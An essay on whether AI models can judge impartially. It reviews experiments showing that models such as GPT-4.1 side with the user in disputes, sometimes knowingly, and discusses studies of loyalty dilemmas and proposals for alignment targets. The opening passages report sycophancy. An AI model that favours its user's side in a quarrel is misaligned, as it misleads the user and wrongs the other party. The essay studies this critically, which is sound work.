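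People also find it hard to ignore what they know, but a model can consult a copy of itself that lacks the information. Christian and Mazor gave each model the verdict of a copy that had not been told which party to a dispute was the user. This greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 79 per cent of cases, more often when the copy had sided with the user (83 per cent) than when it had not (76 per cent). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. This pattern does not establish that the sycophancy was knowing, because a model that weighed the copy's verdict against its own biased one would produce the same result.

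GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 are old models, and these effects may be larger or smaller in current ones. Klem and Peters' results suggest that models still favoured users in 2026.

This technique gives some support to the hope that AI could serve as Smith's impartial spectator. A developer can withhold from a copy of the model which party is the user, while a thief's sister cannot forget that he is her brother. However, the copy keeps every other bias it acquired in training. If its raters were harsh on foreigners, its judgments of a foreign visitor will also be harsh, with or without that information.

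The developer could also withhold the visitor's nationality, but some facts about the parties are morally relevant. If a woman refused to feed a hungry child, for example, it matters whether she was the child's mother. Christian and Mazor accept that fairness sometimes depends on knowing such facts. Someone therefore has to decide which facts to hide, and that decision is a moral judgment that may be partial.

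A model may also be fair without resembling Smith's spectator, who feels sympathy with the people involved. If a model has no feelings, its verdicts cannot express moral disapproval in Westermarck's sense, even if they pass the relationship-change test. They could still help a person notice her own partiality. For example, a woman could describe her brother's theft to a model without mentioning that the thief is her brother and, if its verdict differed from hers, consider why.

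### Should it matter who is close to whom?

An impartial model should ignore the relationship that researchers varied in the experiments on favouring the user, but it is less clear that it should ignore every relationship. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness, and each crime had four levels of seriousness. The researchers asked whether it was right to report the offender, whether people do so in such a situation, and whether the model itself would. With variations in wording, this made 1,296 prompts.

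The study tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. On average, the models judged that reporting the offender was right in more than 90 per cent of cases, but predicted that people would do so in only about half. The witness's closeness to the offender strongly affected their predictions but had little effect on their judgments of what was right. For example, when the burglar was the witness's best friend, o3-mini judged that reporting him was right, but predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were close to their judgments of what was right.

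Soter and colleagues found a similar difference between what people expected to do and what they thought was right. However, the models' predictions of human conduct are not well tested. The researchers compared them with the judgments of only four people on 80 scenarios and did not observe whether anyone reported a crime.

The results do not necessarily show that the models were impartial when they judged what was right, because this test differs from Christian and Mazor's. In most of the questions, the model was an outside observer, and the researchers varied the witness's tie to the offender. A model that would let every sister protect her brother is applying a special obligation, not being partial. A model that always recommends reporting may be impartial but wrong about what siblings owe each other.

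*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* treats the models' neglect of loyalty as a possible fault, because advice that ignores family ties may suit some cultures better than others. It cites the Indian idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, a duty that depends on a person's particular situation. The concern is reasonable, but giving loyalty more weight would not settle what a model should advise, because the Americans and Japanese in Baldwin and colleagues' research disagreed about whether loyalty calls for silence or for reporting.

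The seriousness of the crime matters too. The mildest assault in the study was a shove in a hallway, and a model that advised people to report every shove would be too strict even when the offender was a stranger. The most serious assault left the victim with broken bones, and it would be hard to justify protecting a brother who had done that, particularly if he might do it again. A model that gave the same answer in all these cases would be predictable, but it would often give bad advice.

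It would help to ask the models separately how wrong the offence was and what the witness should do about it. If the offender is her brother, they should judge the offence just as wrong, since his victim suffers the same injury, but their advice may change, for example if she could persuade him to give himself up. A model that changed its advice for good reasons but not its judgment of the offence would be better aligned than one that ignored closeness altogether.

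Even if a chatbot has a special obligation to its user, as a lawyer has to a client, that gives it no reason to mislead a user who asks who was in the wrong in a quarrel. A lawyer can defend a thief without believing that he did nothing wrong, and a chatbot can likewise help its user write an apology or prepare for a hearing. Dale and Saad think there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user, but a quarrel always affects somebody else.

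### Choosing among human judgments

Dale and Saad describe several kinds of alignment target. Developers could align a system with what people prefer, or would prefer if they were better informed. They could use the result of a procedure such as a vote, or state values directly, such as being beneficial to all sentient beings. They could also align the system with whatever values the evidence best supports, without first settling what those values are.

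Debunking arguments could affect each of these targets. Dale and Saad suggest that if evolution gave people preferences for their own group that have nothing to do with moral truth, developers might have to exclude the preferences of people thoroughly influenced by this bias. This could be fairer to outsiders, but it would be hard to decide whom to exclude. Almost everyone favours some group, and developers might well overlook the biases they shared. It would be safer to correct for a particular bias than to exclude a person's judgments altogether, since someone who is unfair to foreigners may still judge a quarrel between two compatriots well.

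Dale and Saad also warn that a system might overcorrect. After learning to reject favouritism towards one's own group, it might also reject justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. They therefore think a system should err on the side of changing its values too little, because a mistaken change in a powerful system could be catastrophic. But if a system starts out with unfair values, such as indifference to outsiders, this caution may preserve them, and outsiders will suffer the consequences while the system waits for better arguments.

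Another proposal is to use people's moral intuitions instead of their preferences. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, define intuitions as moral judgments that people reach automatically and hold with considerable confidence. An intuition can be about a single case, such as torturing a cat for fun, or about a general principle. Cecchini and colleagues would collect intuitions in controlled experiments, try to filter out biased ones, and ask people to justify the rest. They would leave any reasonable conflicts that remained to public debate and political decision.

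This has an advantage over following the majority, which may want a system that exploits a minority. But a judgment can be quick and confident without being impartial, and the experiments on moral hypocrisy do not settle whether people's first reactions are fairer than their considered ones.

The filters also need a standard of reliability. Cecchini and colleagues say that a method is reliable to the extent that it leads to beneficial AI, and that we can ultimately assess this only by the method's long-term effects on society. But developers have to decide which intuitions to use before they know those effects. The relationship-change test could identify some biased intuitions earlier. It would not identify a bias against foreigners if every observer came from the same country, so the experiments would also need observers from the foreigners' country.

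Even if people agreed on how a person should act, they might want something different from a machine. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway train carrying four miners. Someone could save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it would kill another miner. Participants judged a repairman, a robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers themselves. The table shows how many thought it permissible to divert the train, or to program the robot to do so, and how many thought it should happen:

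| Whom or what participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly but were stricter when the description mentioned engineers. Chen and Xie conclude that developers have to choose among three standards: how a person should act, how a machine should act, and how people should program a machine.

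The differences were moderate, and some were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. In all four versions, most participants approved of diverting the train. Every robot has designers, so participants could have thought of the engineers even when the description did not mention them. If a few extra words changed their verdicts by nine percentage points, those verdicts may depend too much on wording to serve as a separate target.

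There may still be a good reason to judge designers more strictly, since they have time to think and decide many cases at once. The experiment did not test partiality, because all the miners were strangers. Researchers could adapt it by asking whether a woman may keep silent about her brother's crime, whether a chatbot may advise her to, and whether a company may design a chatbot that gives this advice to every offender's sister. Someone might forgive the woman and still object to the company's policy, because it would leave many victims without help.

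To avoid relying on a single set of judgments, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all members agreed. One member might judge actions by their consequences, another by duties and a third by common-sense morality. As a test, the researchers could give the members fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think premature death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing. The idea is that an argument that misleads one member is unlikely to mislead all of them.

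This protection has the same limit as averaging. In Dale and Saad's simplest illustration, the members are three instances of GPT-4 that developers have adjusted to represent different views. All three would have learned from the same original text, so they might be equally harsh on foreigners or equally inclined to favour the user. Their agreement would then be no better evidence than agreement among four hundred raters from the shop owner's country. Dale and Saad suggest also varying the members' design and training data, which should help if the sources of the data have different ties.

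The parliament also depends on inaction being safer than action. Dale and Saad acknowledge that it sometimes isn't, for instance when an AI system is driving a car on a motorway. Inaction isn't always safer in moral matters either. If a system already gives foreigners' complaints less weight and only a unanimous vote can change that, a single member who is content with the practice can keep it in place.
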